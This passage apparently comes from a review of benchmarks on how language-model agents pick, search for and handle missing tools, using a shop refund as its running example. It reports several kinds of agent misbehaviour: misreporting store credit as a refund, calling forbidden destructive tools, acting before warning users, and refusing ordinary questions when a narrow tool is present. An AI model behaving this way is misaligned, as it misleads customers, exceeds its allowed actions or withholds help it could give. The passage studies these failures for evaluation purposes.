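The failed prediction is weak evidence about lookalikes in general, because it concerned only one narrow error, calling the right tool on the wrong server. A model that issues store credit instead of a refund has called the wrong tool. In Kamiński and colleagues' analysis of failures, that mistake would most likely count as "tool-blindness", in which the model never calls a tool the task requires. Tool-blindness made up 32% of all unmet requirements, compared with 1.5% for server errors. The stronger evidence that hard negatives did little harm is that accuracy stayed the same.

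Accuracy on DynamicMCPBench is a lenient measure of tool choice because it doesn't penalize extra calls unless the task forbids them. *Mem2ActBench*, by contrast, scores the model's only call.

The recorded responses also make recovery easier, because a call to a distractor that the explorer agent never used normally returns an error, which is a strong hint to try something else. In a real shop, `issue_store_credit` would run and report success, and the model might well tell the customer that everything was settled. DynamicMCPBench may therefore understate how much harm lookalikes do in practice.

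The other two tests may overstate the effect because their labels can count a suitable alternative as wrong. Suppose the most similar tool in *Mem2ActBench* were interchangeable with the right one in a third of the tasks, and the model chose between the two at random. It would then miss the labelled tool in a sixth of all tasks, or about 17%, which is as large as the whole loss from the first similar distractor. A third is plausible, since Zhu and colleagues found alternatives for about two thirds of the steps they checked in another collection. However, the language model that wrote the requests was told to hint at the specific tool, which should have ruled out some alternatives.

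Such disputes are probably rarer on DynamicMCPBench. This may be due more to the removal of near-duplicate tools than to the scoring, which also accepts only one tool for most effects. Kamiński and colleagues separately had language models check 4,500 failed runs for signs that the run had achieved the required effect in another way. The judges accepted 1.83% of the failures on tasks built around hard negatives and 9.83% on tasks built around tools from the same server. Tools on the same server can evidently be more interchangeable than tools with similar descriptions.

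The strength of the models matters too. *Mem2ActBench* uses Qwen2.5 models from 2024, and Zhan and colleagues' models have at most 8 billion parameters. In Repantis and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to make a similar choice and lost only about five points when four other highly ranked functions were listed with the right one. That is a fifth of the loss in *Mem2ActBench*, though the requests were easier.

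How much misleading tools lower a score seems to depend more on the model than on the number of steps in the task. In Mazhar and colleagues' multi-step test with such tools, GPT-6 Luna lost seven times as many points as Gemini 3.8 Flash. A longer task gives a model more chances both to make mistakes and to recover from them.

The choice of distractors therefore matters most when testing small or weak models. With random distractors, such a model could look nearly unaffected by extra tools, even though a real library full of similar tools might halve its score. Existing evidence suggests a much smaller difference for the strongest models, at least where a wrong call does no lasting damage.

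### Other ways to be the wrong tool

Similarity of description is only one reason why a model might pick a tool it shouldn't. Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolMenuBench*, distinguish several others, which the refund can illustrate:

- A *near-duplicate* has almost the same name or description but different requirements or effects, such as a `refund_order` tool that works only for cancelled orders.
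- An *argument-compatible* tool accepts the same input but does something else. `cancel_order` and `issue_refund` might both take an order number, so the wrong call runs without an error.
- A *premature* tool is right, but not yet. `send_email` belongs at the end of the task, and calling it first would confirm a refund that hasn't happened.
- A *risky* tool has serious consequences if the model calls it by mistake, for example by deleting a record or sharing a file.

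The benchmark also includes tools that sound relevant but don't help, and tools from unrelated fields. Its 30 tasks involve calendars, email, files and contacts. The tools are synthetic, and a simple program computes the result of each call. Seven models attempted the tasks with libraries of 25, 100 and 250 tools, once with mixed distractors and once with each type alone.

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, uses a similar design. It starts from the idea that a tool can be relevant to a request and still be useless at the current step. The researchers tested four models on 102 tasks with a library of 100 synthetic tools. Both papers compare ways of choosing which tools to show a model, including a filter that the two researchers designed.

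### Showing only the next needed tool

The filter uses a "contract" for each tool, which lists the information the tool needs and the information or change it produces. If s is the set of facts known so far, a tool with requirements R can run when s contains every item in R. After the call, the new state is s ∪ E, where E is the set of the tool's effects.

In an example from *ToolChoiceConfusion*, a user wants to move a dentist's appointment to 4 PM. The filter starts with the date, a description of the event and the new time, and its goal is an updated event. `update_event` produces that result but needs the event's identifier, which `search_events` can supply. The filter tries every tool that can run, adds its effects, and continues from each resulting state until it reaches the goal. The shortest route is `search_events` followed by `update_event`, so the filter shows the model only `search_events`.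 After that call, it repeats the calculation and shows only `update_event`, so the model never sees the tools for creating and deleting events.

The table compares this filter with five alternatives by the percentage of tasks solved and the average number of wrong and premature calls per task. The *ToolMenuBench* results are for the mixture of distractors.

| Tools shown | ToolChoiceConfusion: solved | Wrong calls | Premature calls | ToolMenuBench: solved | Wrong calls | Premature calls |
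|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83% | 1.25 | 0.03 | 32.1% | 2.78 | 0.04 |
| Top 5 by shared words | 61% | 2.36 | 0.03 | 22.1% | 2.56 | 0.87 |
| Top 10 by shared words | 72% | 1.93 | 0.06 | 22.4% | 2.59 | 0.63 |
| All that can run now | 65% | 1.98 | 0.00 | 24.0% | 3.40 | 0.00 |
| All on a route to the goal | 99% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 24.0% | 3.40 | 0.00 |
| Next needed tool only | 99% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 85.7% | 0.53 | 0.00 |

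In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, the option "all on a route to the goal" shows only the tools on the shortest route, 1.9 on average, which is close to an oracle toolset. Showing the full library of 100 tools instead lowered average success from 99% to 83%, a distraction loss of 16 points. Results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova 2 Lite solved every task with all 100 tools, while Claude 3.5 Haiku solved only 48%, compared with 94% when it saw one tool at a time.

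Nova 2 Lite solved every task even though it made 1.1 wrong calls per task with the full library. In that paper, any call that differs from the next one in the intended solution counts as wrong, including a harmless extra call such as reading an event before updating it. The number of wrong calls is therefore a poor measure of how many tasks a model will fail.

Tools for later steps did little harm in that test. Showing them to the models alongside the next needed tool didn't change how many tasks the models solved, and added only 0.02 wrong calls per task. Premature calls were also rare in both papers when the models had the full library, at one per 25 to 33 tasks.

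Premature calls became common only in *ToolMenuBench*, and only when the filter picked tools by shared words. This is probably because such a filter drops tools for earlier steps, such as `look_up_order`, so the model tries to issue the refund without an order number. The first paper found no such increase, but it counted only premature calls that write, send, share or delete something.

In separate tests of each distractor type with the next-tool filter, success ranged from 84.4% with premature distractors to 90.6% with near-duplicates. But the filter hides nearly all the distractors, so the models had little chance to mistake them for the right tool. These figures therefore can't show which type would mislead a model most if it saw the whole list.

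### How often do models call risky tools?

Suresh Babu and Iyer report that the filter reduced "risky-tool exposure" from about 207 per task to 0.71. Exposure is the number of times a risky tool appeared on the model's list across all steps of a task. Any filter that shortens the list will reduce this number, and it does not measure how often a model would have called one of those tools.

In 8,496 DynamicMCPBench runs, the model had access to a destructive tool that the task did not allow it to use. It called that tool in 75 of those runs, or 0.9%, and the rate was low even for the weakest models. A 0.9% rate may still be too high for a business. If a shop's agent made the mistake equally often, it would take about 90 forbidden actions in 10,000 such conversations. Hiding the tools that an agent doesn't need would prevent these calls, whichever model the shop uses.

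### Synthetic tools and home-made filters

The success of the next-tool filter is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. The filter must find a complete route to the goal before it can show the first step, so the model only has to fill in the arguments for the one tool it sees. In effect, the model receives a new oracle toolset at every step. A success rate of 99% mainly confirms that the contracts are correct and that the models can follow them.

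Suresh Babu and Iyer tested their filter on tools, contracts and tasks they wrote themselves. The filter also receives the goal as an exact list of facts, while a real system would have to work it out from the customer's message. They acknowledge that incomplete contracts or a wrong estimate of the current state could make the filter hide a tool the model needs. The competing filters were also weak, since neither paper tested an embedding retriever.

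In *ToolMenuBench*, the models solved only 32.1% of tasks when they saw all the tools, even though a third of those runs used a library of just 25 tools. The older models in the first paper scored 83% with 100 tools. The low score in *ToolMenuBench* may be due more to the simulated environment than to the distractors.

The results for individual models are stranger. With the next-tool filter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 62.2% of the tasks and made 1.17 wrong calls per task, even though its list normally held only one tool, meant to be the right one. Perhaps it called tools that weren't on the list, or the program counted calls with faulty arguments as wrong. Either way, the model was not choosing a lookalike over the right tool. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved every task under the same conditions.

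The filter also depends on whoever writes the contracts knowing what each tool really does, and the need for that knowledge is what makes hard negatives so difficult to build. If the contracts for `issue_refund` and `create_credit` both list "customer compensated" as the effect, the filter can't tell them apart and may show the model only the wrong one. More precise contracts would distinguish money on a card from credit in a store account.

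## What does a model do when the tool it needs is missing?

Many models carry on with whatever tools they have. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai et al., 2026) removed essential tools from 1,036 tasks and instructed nine models to check first whether each task was possible. The best model still went ahead 23.5% of the time, and five of the nine went ahead more than half the time.

An oracle toolset always includes the tools a task needs, but retrieval often misses them. On DynamicMCPBench, the top eight retrieved tools lacked a needed tool for 52% of tasks. The tools the retriever does return are hard for the model to reject, because they were picked for their similarity to the request. If the shop's retriever misses `issue_refund`, the model might be given `look_up_order`, `refund_status`, `issue_store_credit`, `exchange_item` and `send_email`. All of them are relevant to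 a complaint about a broken kettle, but none can return the customer's money.

### Which responses deserve credit?

With `issue_refund` missing, the model could respond in several ways:

| Response | In the refund example | Should it get credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Use a wrong tool | Issues store credit and reports a refund | No |
| Find another route | Returns the money with a different tool | Yes, if the result is the same and the shop allows it |
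| Invent a tool or a result | Calls a tool that isn't on the list, or says the refund has gone through | No |
| Search again | Looks for a tool that returns money to a card | Depends on what it does next |
| Answer without tools | Explains how refunds work | Not here, but yes if the customer only had a question |
| Ask | Offers store credit and waits for a reply | Yes |
| Decline | Says it can't issue the refund and suggests contacting staff | Yes |

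Asking and declining are correct here, but a benchmark should report them separately from completed tasks, because the customer still has no refund. Many benchmarks don't distinguish these responses. On DynamicMCPBench, where almost no run succeeds without a needed tool, declining and issuing store credit both count as failures.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks for tasks that call for an action. A program looks for forbidden changes in the log of tool calls, and a language model judges whether the final reply declines or asks for clarification. A model fails if it stops without explanation or if it acts first and explains later. In one example, agents cancelled a flight, found no suitable replacement, and only then told the user about the problem.

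AgentAbstain has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version can be done and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to act. A model gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. These scores are averages over eight kinds of problem, and missing tools are only one of them.

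### Irrelevance tests

The irrelevance test in BFCL is much simpler. The model receives a request along with functions that can't help with it, and it passes if it calls none of them. According to EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, the fourth version of BFCL has 1,124 such requests among its 5,106 items.

Scores in recent papers mostly lie between 65% and 90%. In *TOUMAII* (2026), a small IBM model, Granite 4.1 3B, scored 76.0%, and fine-tuning on some sets of tool-calling examples lowered this to between 66% and 69%. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), fine-tuning also lowered one model's score on the main set of irrelevance requests, from 88.8% to 75.0%. Training a model to call tools can evidently make it call them too readily. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), adding GPT-4o as a reviewer raised an agent's score from 84.9% to 89.6%.

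A model that never calls a tool would score 100%, so the score means little without the model's accuracy on requests that do need one. The score also depends on which irrelevant tools the model sees. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, point out that such tests typically pair requests with random tools. They built families of tools that take the same arguments but do different jobs, such as checking whether a game is on sale for PlayStation or for Nintendo Switch. They then gave five small open models a request meant for one tool, along with a different tool from the same family.

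When the available tool was random, no model called it more than 0.16% of the time. When it came from the same family, four models called it 34% to 42% of the time, and the fifth called it 10.5% of the time. With four more matching arguments, the highest rate was 90.4%. Replacing one argument with something the request didn't mention reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong calls by 58%. This is good evidence that the matching arguments themselves encourage the error.

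In the shop, `issue_store_credit` could be an argument-compatible tool of this kind, and a retriever is far more likely than a random draw to give it to the model. Given the scores above, BFCL's requests are probably harder than random pairs, but a good result on them is still weak evidence of what a model will do after a failed search.

Telling the models to point out when no tool fits lowered the rate of wrong calls by an average of only 11 points. In a smaller test, letting Qwen3-14B reason first lowered its rate of wrong calls from 50.8% to 29.2%. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters and did no better than the one with 4 billion, but the study included no frontier models.

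### Removing a tool from a task

BFCL also has 200 conversations in which a needed function disappears for one turn and returns on the next. By the benchmark's definition, the model should ask or explain during that turn, without calling a tool. But Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the scoring program skips the turn, so asking earns no credit and guessing lowers the score only if it spoils a later step. BFCL's developers added a check for this in October 2024 but removed it eight days later.

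Liu and Han scored the turn themselves by comparing each conversation with a matching one in which nothing was missing. They used 223 pairs, 116 with a missing function and 107 with a missing detail, such as which stock to buy. Their score is the average of two rates:

score = ½ × (share of complete turns on which the model acts + share of incomplete turns on which it holds back)

Only calls that would change something count as acting, so a model can look things up before it asks. GPT-5.4 ranked first of seven models with 80.7%, but sixth under BFCL's official scoring of the same conversations.

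When a function was missing, the models still tried to change something in 343 of 812 cases, or 42%. Only five of these attempts called the missing function, so inventing a tool was much rarer than using another real one. Some of the other attempts worked. For instance, a model can move a file without the move command by copying it and deleting the original. Depending on the model, 14% to 24% of the attempts that Liu and Han could check reached the intended result.

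Instructing GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions raised its official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points, with no detectable change in how well it judged when to act. Most of the improvement came from later turns, where the model now continued instead of stopping. It also acted on 22.8% of the turns with a missing detail, twice as often as before, so tuning a model to this score could make it guess more often.

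Cheng and colleagues removed tools more automatically. They had three models solve tasks from four existing benchmarks, including BFCL and τ-bench. If all three models used a tool for a task, the researchers considered the tool essential and removed it. Human reviewers checked a sample of 283 tasks and judged about 94% impossible without the removed tools. The other 6% show that three models can all use a tool that a task doesn't require.

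GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B wrongly continued on about 24% of these tasks, compared with 45% to 74% for the other seven models. On the τ-bench tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued 99.1% of the time. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B also solved the fewest of the original tasks, at 50% to 51%, while the others solved 57% to 60%. They may have given up on some tasks they could have completed, which the rate of wrong continuations does not measure.

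Some models gave the right answer even though the essential tools were missing. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these models had overfitted to the benchmarks. Alternatively, some tasks may have needed only information or a calculation that the model could supply itself.

### ToolMATH

Mathematics makes this second possibility easy to study. *ToolMath* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses competition problems with worked solutions. A language model turned the solution steps into reusable Python functions, such as one that lists the common divisors of two numbers. The functions from a problem's own solution are its gold tools, and functions from other problems serve as distractors. The model under test sees each tool's schema but not its code.

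Three models checked every function on five test inputs, and the researchers repaired some of the faulty ones by hand. They kept a problem only if at least one of seven models could solve it using a gold tool. The final benchmark, ToolMATH, has 7,699 problems and 12,369 tools.

The distractors come in five levels of similarity:

1. random tools from other branches of mathematics
2. random tools from the whole library
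3. random tools from the same branch
4. tools whose names and descriptions are closest in meaning to those of the gold tools
5. tools that share the most mathematical keywords with the gold tools, with closeness in meaning as the tie-breaker

At each level, the model can receive 5, 10, 20 or 50 distractors. Each longer list contains all the tools on the shorter ones, so comparisons between lengths do not depend on a new random draw. The model gets the gold tools alone, the gold tools with distractors, only the distractors, or, as a baseline, no tools.

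The table shows results with five distractors from level 3. The last two columns give the percentage of problems on which the model called at least one tool.

| Model | Solved: gold tools only | Solved: gold tools and distractors | Solved: distractors only | Used tools: gold tools only | Used tools: distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.6 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 65.6 | 15.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 5.4 | 17.6 |
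| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9 | 55.3 | 49.8 | 86.4 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 89.1 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 22 | 14.6 | 8.1 | 90.7 | 92.9 |

(Llama's first figure is a calculation from its accuracy with and without tool calls.)

The three strongest models hardly needed the tools, so removing them barely changed their scores. Claude still adjusted its tool use appropriately, using tools on 66% of problems when it had the right ones and on 15% when it didn't. Llama used tools on over 90% of problems in both cases and lost well over half its score without the right ones. A model can't refund a customer without a tool, however well it reasons, so the strong models' results here don't apply to tasks that require an action.

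Some distractors turned out to be useful. To calculate 2a + 3b for two complex numbers, Qwen treated them as vectors and used a tool for adding vectors. Choi and colleagues rightly count such an answer as correct, since the problem requires a number, not a particular tool.

For the three weaker models, a breakdown by number of steps also includes results without tools. The next table gives the percentage of three-step problems each model solved, with level 1 distractors, which come from other branches of mathematics. The breakdown seems to use a different sample of problems, because GPT-4o-mini scores much higher than in the first table.

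| Model | No tools | Gold tools only | 5 distractors only | 50 distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 82 | 67 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 82 | 78 | 78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30 | 45 | 14 | 38 |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama did worse with five unrelated tools than with none. They did better with 50 than with five, perhaps because a longer list is more likely to contain something useful. Qwen solved far more problems with five unrelated tools than with none, though the tools are unlikely to be the reason. In the runs with tools, the models followed instructions to write a plan first and then work through it step by step. If the runs without tools lacked these instructions, that could explain much of Qwen's improvement.

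ToolMATH-Hard, a harder set of 329 problems, depends more on the gold tools. On its seven-step problems, Qwen solved 18% with no tools and 77% with tools people wrote for the set. GPT-4o-mini went from 9% to 59%.

ToolMATH could also reproduce what a model faces after a failed search, by removing the gold tools and leaving only close lookalikes from levels 4 and 5. But Choi and colleagues report results without gold tools only for levels 1 to 3, where the distractors are random, so they provide little evidence of how lookalikes affect a model that lacks the right tool.

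### When an unneeded tool gets in the way

A tool can also stop a model from answering a question that needs no tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, each with one tool. One question in each pair needs the tool, such as what the weather is in Paris now. The other is on the same subject but outside the tool's function, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

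They put the second kind of question to six models with and without the tool. A language model judged the answers. Without the tool, the models answered 98.2% correctly. With it, they answered only 63.5%, but the effect varied enormously:

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Called the tool | Correct with the tool and an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
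| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

Unnecessary tool calls can't explain most of Flash-Lite's failures, because it gave 383 wrong answers but called the tool only 39 times. In one case, it correctly named an anemometer without the tool, but with the weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. An irrelevance test that checks only for tool calls would give it a score of 92.2%, even though it answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly.

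Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may discuss. To test this, they added instructions to the system prompt telling the model that tools are optional and don't restrict its general knowledge, and that it should answer directly if the tool doesn't suit the question. The average rate of correct answers rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, which supports their explanation.

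The instruction also made some models call a tool less often when they needed one. GPT-OSS called the tool on 94.4% of the questions that required it without the instruction and on 72.4% with it. Its share of correct answers on those questions fell from 84.6% to 79.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. But Llama and Flash-Lite improved so much on the same questions that the average over all six models rose from about 80% to 88%. These answer rates are less reliable than the ones in the table, because the judge saw only the question and the reply and could not check facts such as the current weather in Paris.

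With an earlier successful tool call in the conversation, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool appeared, but they lost 232 others. Each model answered each question once per condition, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the results for GPT-OSS and Grok show that the problem is avoidable.

### What a test has to include

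To measure how a model handles a missing tool, a tester needs to run the same task with and without that tool. In the kettle example, one run would include `issue_refund`, and the other would omit it but keep `issue_store_credit` and the other lookalikes. The tester should also remove any other tool that can refund the customer, or accept its use as correct. Scoring has to cover both the model's actions and its reply, because the model may issue store credit before telling the customer it can't give a refund.

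A model's score can depend on how the tester combines the two runs. Suppose a model acts correctly on 90% of the possible tasks and declines correctly on 60% of the impossible ones. Averaging the rates, as Liu and Han do, gives 75%. Requiring success on both versions of a task, as in AgentAbstain, gives between 50% and 60%. A model that always declines would get 50% by the first method and zero by the second, so testers should also report the two rates separately.

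The tester also needs a run with the same instructions but no tools. If the model can solve a task in that run, as strong models usually can in ToolMATH, removing a tool doesn't test whether the model declines when it should. The test should also include some questions that need no tool, such as what a one-year warranty usually covers. If a model answers such a question without tools but refuses when it has `issue_refund`, the refusal isn't due to a lack of knowledge.

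## What changes when the model searches for tools as it works?

With repeated searches, a model can look for a tool when it finds that it needs one. This makes a large difference on long tasks. The three models that solved no PlanBench-XL tasks with the top 50 tools from a single search solved 19% to 37% when Mazhar and colleagues gave them MCP-Zero, which lets a model keep searching by describing the tool it needs. Their scores were still far below those with the gold tools. The model now does part of the searching, so it can fail to find the right tool as well as fail to use it correctly.

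### The refund in three searches

Suppose the shop's agent starts with nothing but a search tool that returns five results. It searches for a way to refund an order and finds `issue_refund`. It calls the tool with the customer's email address, and the call fails because the tool requires an order number. Nothing in the customer's message hinted at this, but the model can now search for a way to find an order by email address, which brings up `look_up_order`. It gets the number, issues the refund, and searches a third time for a tool that sends emails. (A more careful model would notice the required order number in the schema of `issue_refund` and skip the failed call.)

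A single search on the customer's message would have to find all three tools at once. With several searches, each query can draw on what the model has learned so far, and its wording can be much closer to the tool's description. But the model can also go wrong in new ways:

- It can write a poor query. If it asks for one tool that looks up an order, refunds it and emails the customer, it may get nothing useful, because no such tool exists.
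- It can stop too early. After the failed call, it might tell the customer that it can't issue refunds.
- It can search in circles, rephrasing the same request and getting the same five tools until it runs out of turns.
- It can let an early mistake steer later searches. If it settles for `issue_store_credit`, it may next search for the customer's credit account, then for a way to top it up. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, but none of them leads to a refund.

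### How PlanBench-XL works

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) tests this kind of searching with 327 retail tasks. The tasks involve 56 types of information, such as an order number or a refund status. Each working tool takes between one and five known types and returns a new one, so a program can work out every valid route from the facts in a request to the answer.

The library of 1,665 tools is less varied than its size suggests, because only 185 of them work properly. Each of these has five unreliable versions, such as one that returns outdated data, with descriptions that mention the fault. The other 555 tools are exactly enough to supply the three decoys per working tool that the benchmark uses in its blocked mode.

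At each turn, the model can search, call a tool it has already found, or answer. It has up to 100 turns and can search in three ways:

- *From known evidence:* it asks what it can find out with, say, a shipment number.
- *From the goal:* it asks which tools return a refund status.
- *From both:* it asks for a tool that leads from one to the other.

The retriever matches the model's wording to the 56 types and returns up to 30 tools with the right inputs or outputs. It lists working tools first, and no request matches more than 14 of them, so the limit never excludes a working tool. If no single tool fits, the retriever reports this and suggests looking for intermediate steps.

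That is much more help than a text-similarity search would give, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that finding tools can be harder in real products. They checked the retriever by giving Qwen3-8B 185 tasks that each needed one tool. Its searches returned the right tool 92% of the time, and it solved 86% of the tasks. Given these results, the retriever is unlikely to be the main reason that Qwen3-8B solved none of the tasks in the full benchmark.

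### Results on PlanBench-XL

In the default mode, the searches return working tools mixed with unreliable ones. An answer counts only if it is correct and the model reached it through valid calls.

| Model | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Searches per tool call | Invalid tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 20 | 1.6 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 31 | 2.8 | 8.3% |
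| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | 58 | 10.4 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 23 | 2.7 | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | 19 | 2.2 | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.1% | 11 | 2.0 | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8% | 12 | 1.6 | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.9% | 36 | 0.1 | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 26 | 0.2 | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 22 | 1.5 | 18.0% |

Models that searched more did not reliably solve more tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash ran more than ten searches for every tool call and took three times as many turns as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but solved far fewer tasks. The two smaller Qwen models had the opposite problem and hardly searched. More than half of GPT-5.4 Mini's calls were invalid, for example because they were to tools it had not yet found or lacked required inputs.

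Liu and colleagues conclude that to search effectively, a model has to work both forwards from known evidence and backwards from the goal. Across ten models, those that searched backwards more often also solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.80. Llama 3.1 8B searched forwards about 17 times as often as backwards. Searching backwards plausibly helps, since a model that only searches for possible next steps has nothing to direct it towards the answer. But the ten models differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that a weak model would improve if it searched backwards more often.

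### When tools on the route stop working

The blocked mode replaces some of the tools on the valid routes with decoys, but always leaves at least one complete route. The decoys come in three kinds. If the model needs a tool that returns a refund's status, one kind of decoy returns an error message. Another returns a false value, such as a refund status of "tuna". The third does a related job, such as returning the status of the order, and is described as doing that.

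GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 52% to about 30% when the blocking left little more than one route, and to 11% when the remaining route was the longest one. Decoys that silently returned false values did the most damage. The four models in this analysis passed such a value to a later tool call in 42% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 56%, but they never passed on an error message.

The misleading tools made up at most 3% of the decoys that any of the four models called. This fits the earlier evidence that similar-looking tools rarely mislead stronger models, at least when the descriptions are accurate. Decoys that fail silently are harder to avoid because their descriptions match the working tool's.

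Giving the models more chances to search didn't solve the problem. In one test, the researchers told each model to keep exploring whenever it tried to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times per task. Most models gained less than five points, even though each reminder revealed that the answer was wrong.

### Where the searches go wrong

In most failed runs on PlanBench-XL, the model finds a useful fact, then makes a call that doesn't bring it closer to the answer, and makes no further progress. This pattern accounts for 72% of GPT-5.4's failures in the default mode and 71% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Across four models, the model made further progress after such a call in only 3% of failures.

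In failed runs, the model had already found at least one tool that would have helped before 78% of its unhelpful calls. Models tended to call tools they had found recently. When a useful tool was available, it had often come from an earlier search, more than two searches back in 45% of cases. In the refund example, the model would find `look_up_order`, search for something else, and then try one of the new tools instead of calling `look_up_order`.

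The models also differed in how they ended a failed run:

| Model | Most common ending | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Says it can't find the answer | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Keeps searching without reaching an answer | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gives a wrong value | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Gives a wrong value | 82% |

GPT-5.4 gave up despite instructions that every task had a solution. For a customer, giving up is still better than a made-up refund date. A benchmark that reports only the share of tasks solved does not distinguish between the three endings.

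### LiveMCPBench

Unlike PlanBench-XL, *LiveMCPBench* uses real software, with 70 MCP servers that offer 527 tools. Its 95 everyday tasks, such as summarising today's news and saving it as a PDF, cover office work, lifestyle, leisure, finance, travel and shopping. Three computer science students proposed tasks and tried them with the tools, and three others checked them, cutting 300 candidates to 95.

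The agent can search for tools at any point, and each search returns five tools. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, judges from the record of the run whether the agent achieved the task's key points, so any workable choice of tools can pass. Its verdicts matched those of human judges about 80% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 79% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4 71% and GPT-5 53%. The other nine models solved between 31% and 48%. Sonnet searched three times per task and used 2.7 different tools on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro searched 1.4 times and used one tool. Many of the weaker models probably stopped searching too soon, since the tasks usually need several tools. But Opus searched more than Sonnet and solved fewer tasks, so the number of searches alone doesn't explain the ranking.

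Human annotators sorted the two Claude models' failures by cause and attributed nearly half to retrieval. They counted a failure as a retrieval error if the model searched for a suitable tool and the library had one, but the search did not return it. For instance, a model searched for a tool to convert a YouTube video to MP3, but the right tool's documentation described extracting audio tracks. The other categories were poor queries, incorrect calls and problems such as network timeouts. By the automatic judge's count, the two models failed 48 runs, so retrieval errors made up roughly two dozen cases. The share could be quite different for models that search less.

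Other tests with Sonnet varied the search settings. Its success rate fell from 79% to 64% when each search returned one tool instead of five, but returning ten was no better than returning five. A different embedding model lowered the score by two points, which is well within chance for 95 tasks.

These results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and most of the scores would probably be higher today. The closest recent comparison is Mazhar and colleagues' test on MCP-Atlas, which also uses real MCP servers. With repeated searches over a library of 1,897 tools, GPT-6 Luna solved 52% of the tasks, GLM-5.3 Flash 73% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 77%. The tasks and scoring differ, so we can't use these figures to measure progress since LiveMCPBench, but they show that small models can now do well with a larger library.

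### MCP-Zero: describing the tool that is missing

Fei, Zheng and Feng (2025), in *MCP-Zero*, let the model write a short request whenever it lacks a tool. The request has two fields, one for the kind of server and one for the operation. For the refund, these might be "online shop orders" and "find an order by customer email". The system first picks servers that match the first field, then ranks their tools by

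score = (s_server × s_tool) × max(s_server, s_tool)

where s_server and s_tool are the cosine similarities between each field and the matching description. The last factor favours a tool with one very good match. For example, similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of 0.32, while two similarities of 0.65 give only 0.27. LiveMCPBench's agent uses the same formula.

Fei and colleagues tested the method on a library of 48 tools from API-Bank, without the server step. The table shows how often each approach picked the right tool in single-turn conversations. Searching with the user's own words doesn't involve the model, so that approach has the same score in every column.

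| Approach | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search with the user's message | 71.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| All 48 schemas in the prompt | 69.2% | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Search with a request written by the model | 95.2% | 95.2% | 96.6% |

Letting the model write the search request raised accuracy by 24 to 25 points over searching with the user's message, and by 25 to 30 points in longer conversations. This is strong evidence that much of the difficulty comes from how people phrase their requests, not from the retriever. Compared with showing the model all the tools, the method made little difference to accuracy for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, but it reduced the average prompt from 6,308 tokens to 111.

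The test measured only whether the first tool was correct, not whether the model finished a task. In the later test by Mazhar and colleagues, MCP-Zero's advantage over a single search was smaller and depended on the model.

### ToolOmni: training a model to search

MCP-Zero changes only the instructions and the search system. Huang and colleagues instead trained ToolOmni, built from a model with 4 billion parameters, to search. They first fine-tuned the model on about 28,000 examples of searching and 33,000 of tool use, then used reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each skill. They rewarded a search when it found the annotated tools and the model kept them, and a run when it led to a correct answer. Without the reinforcement learning, the quality of the search results (nDCG) fell from 78.3 to 49.3, and task success fell from 52.5% to 23.8%.

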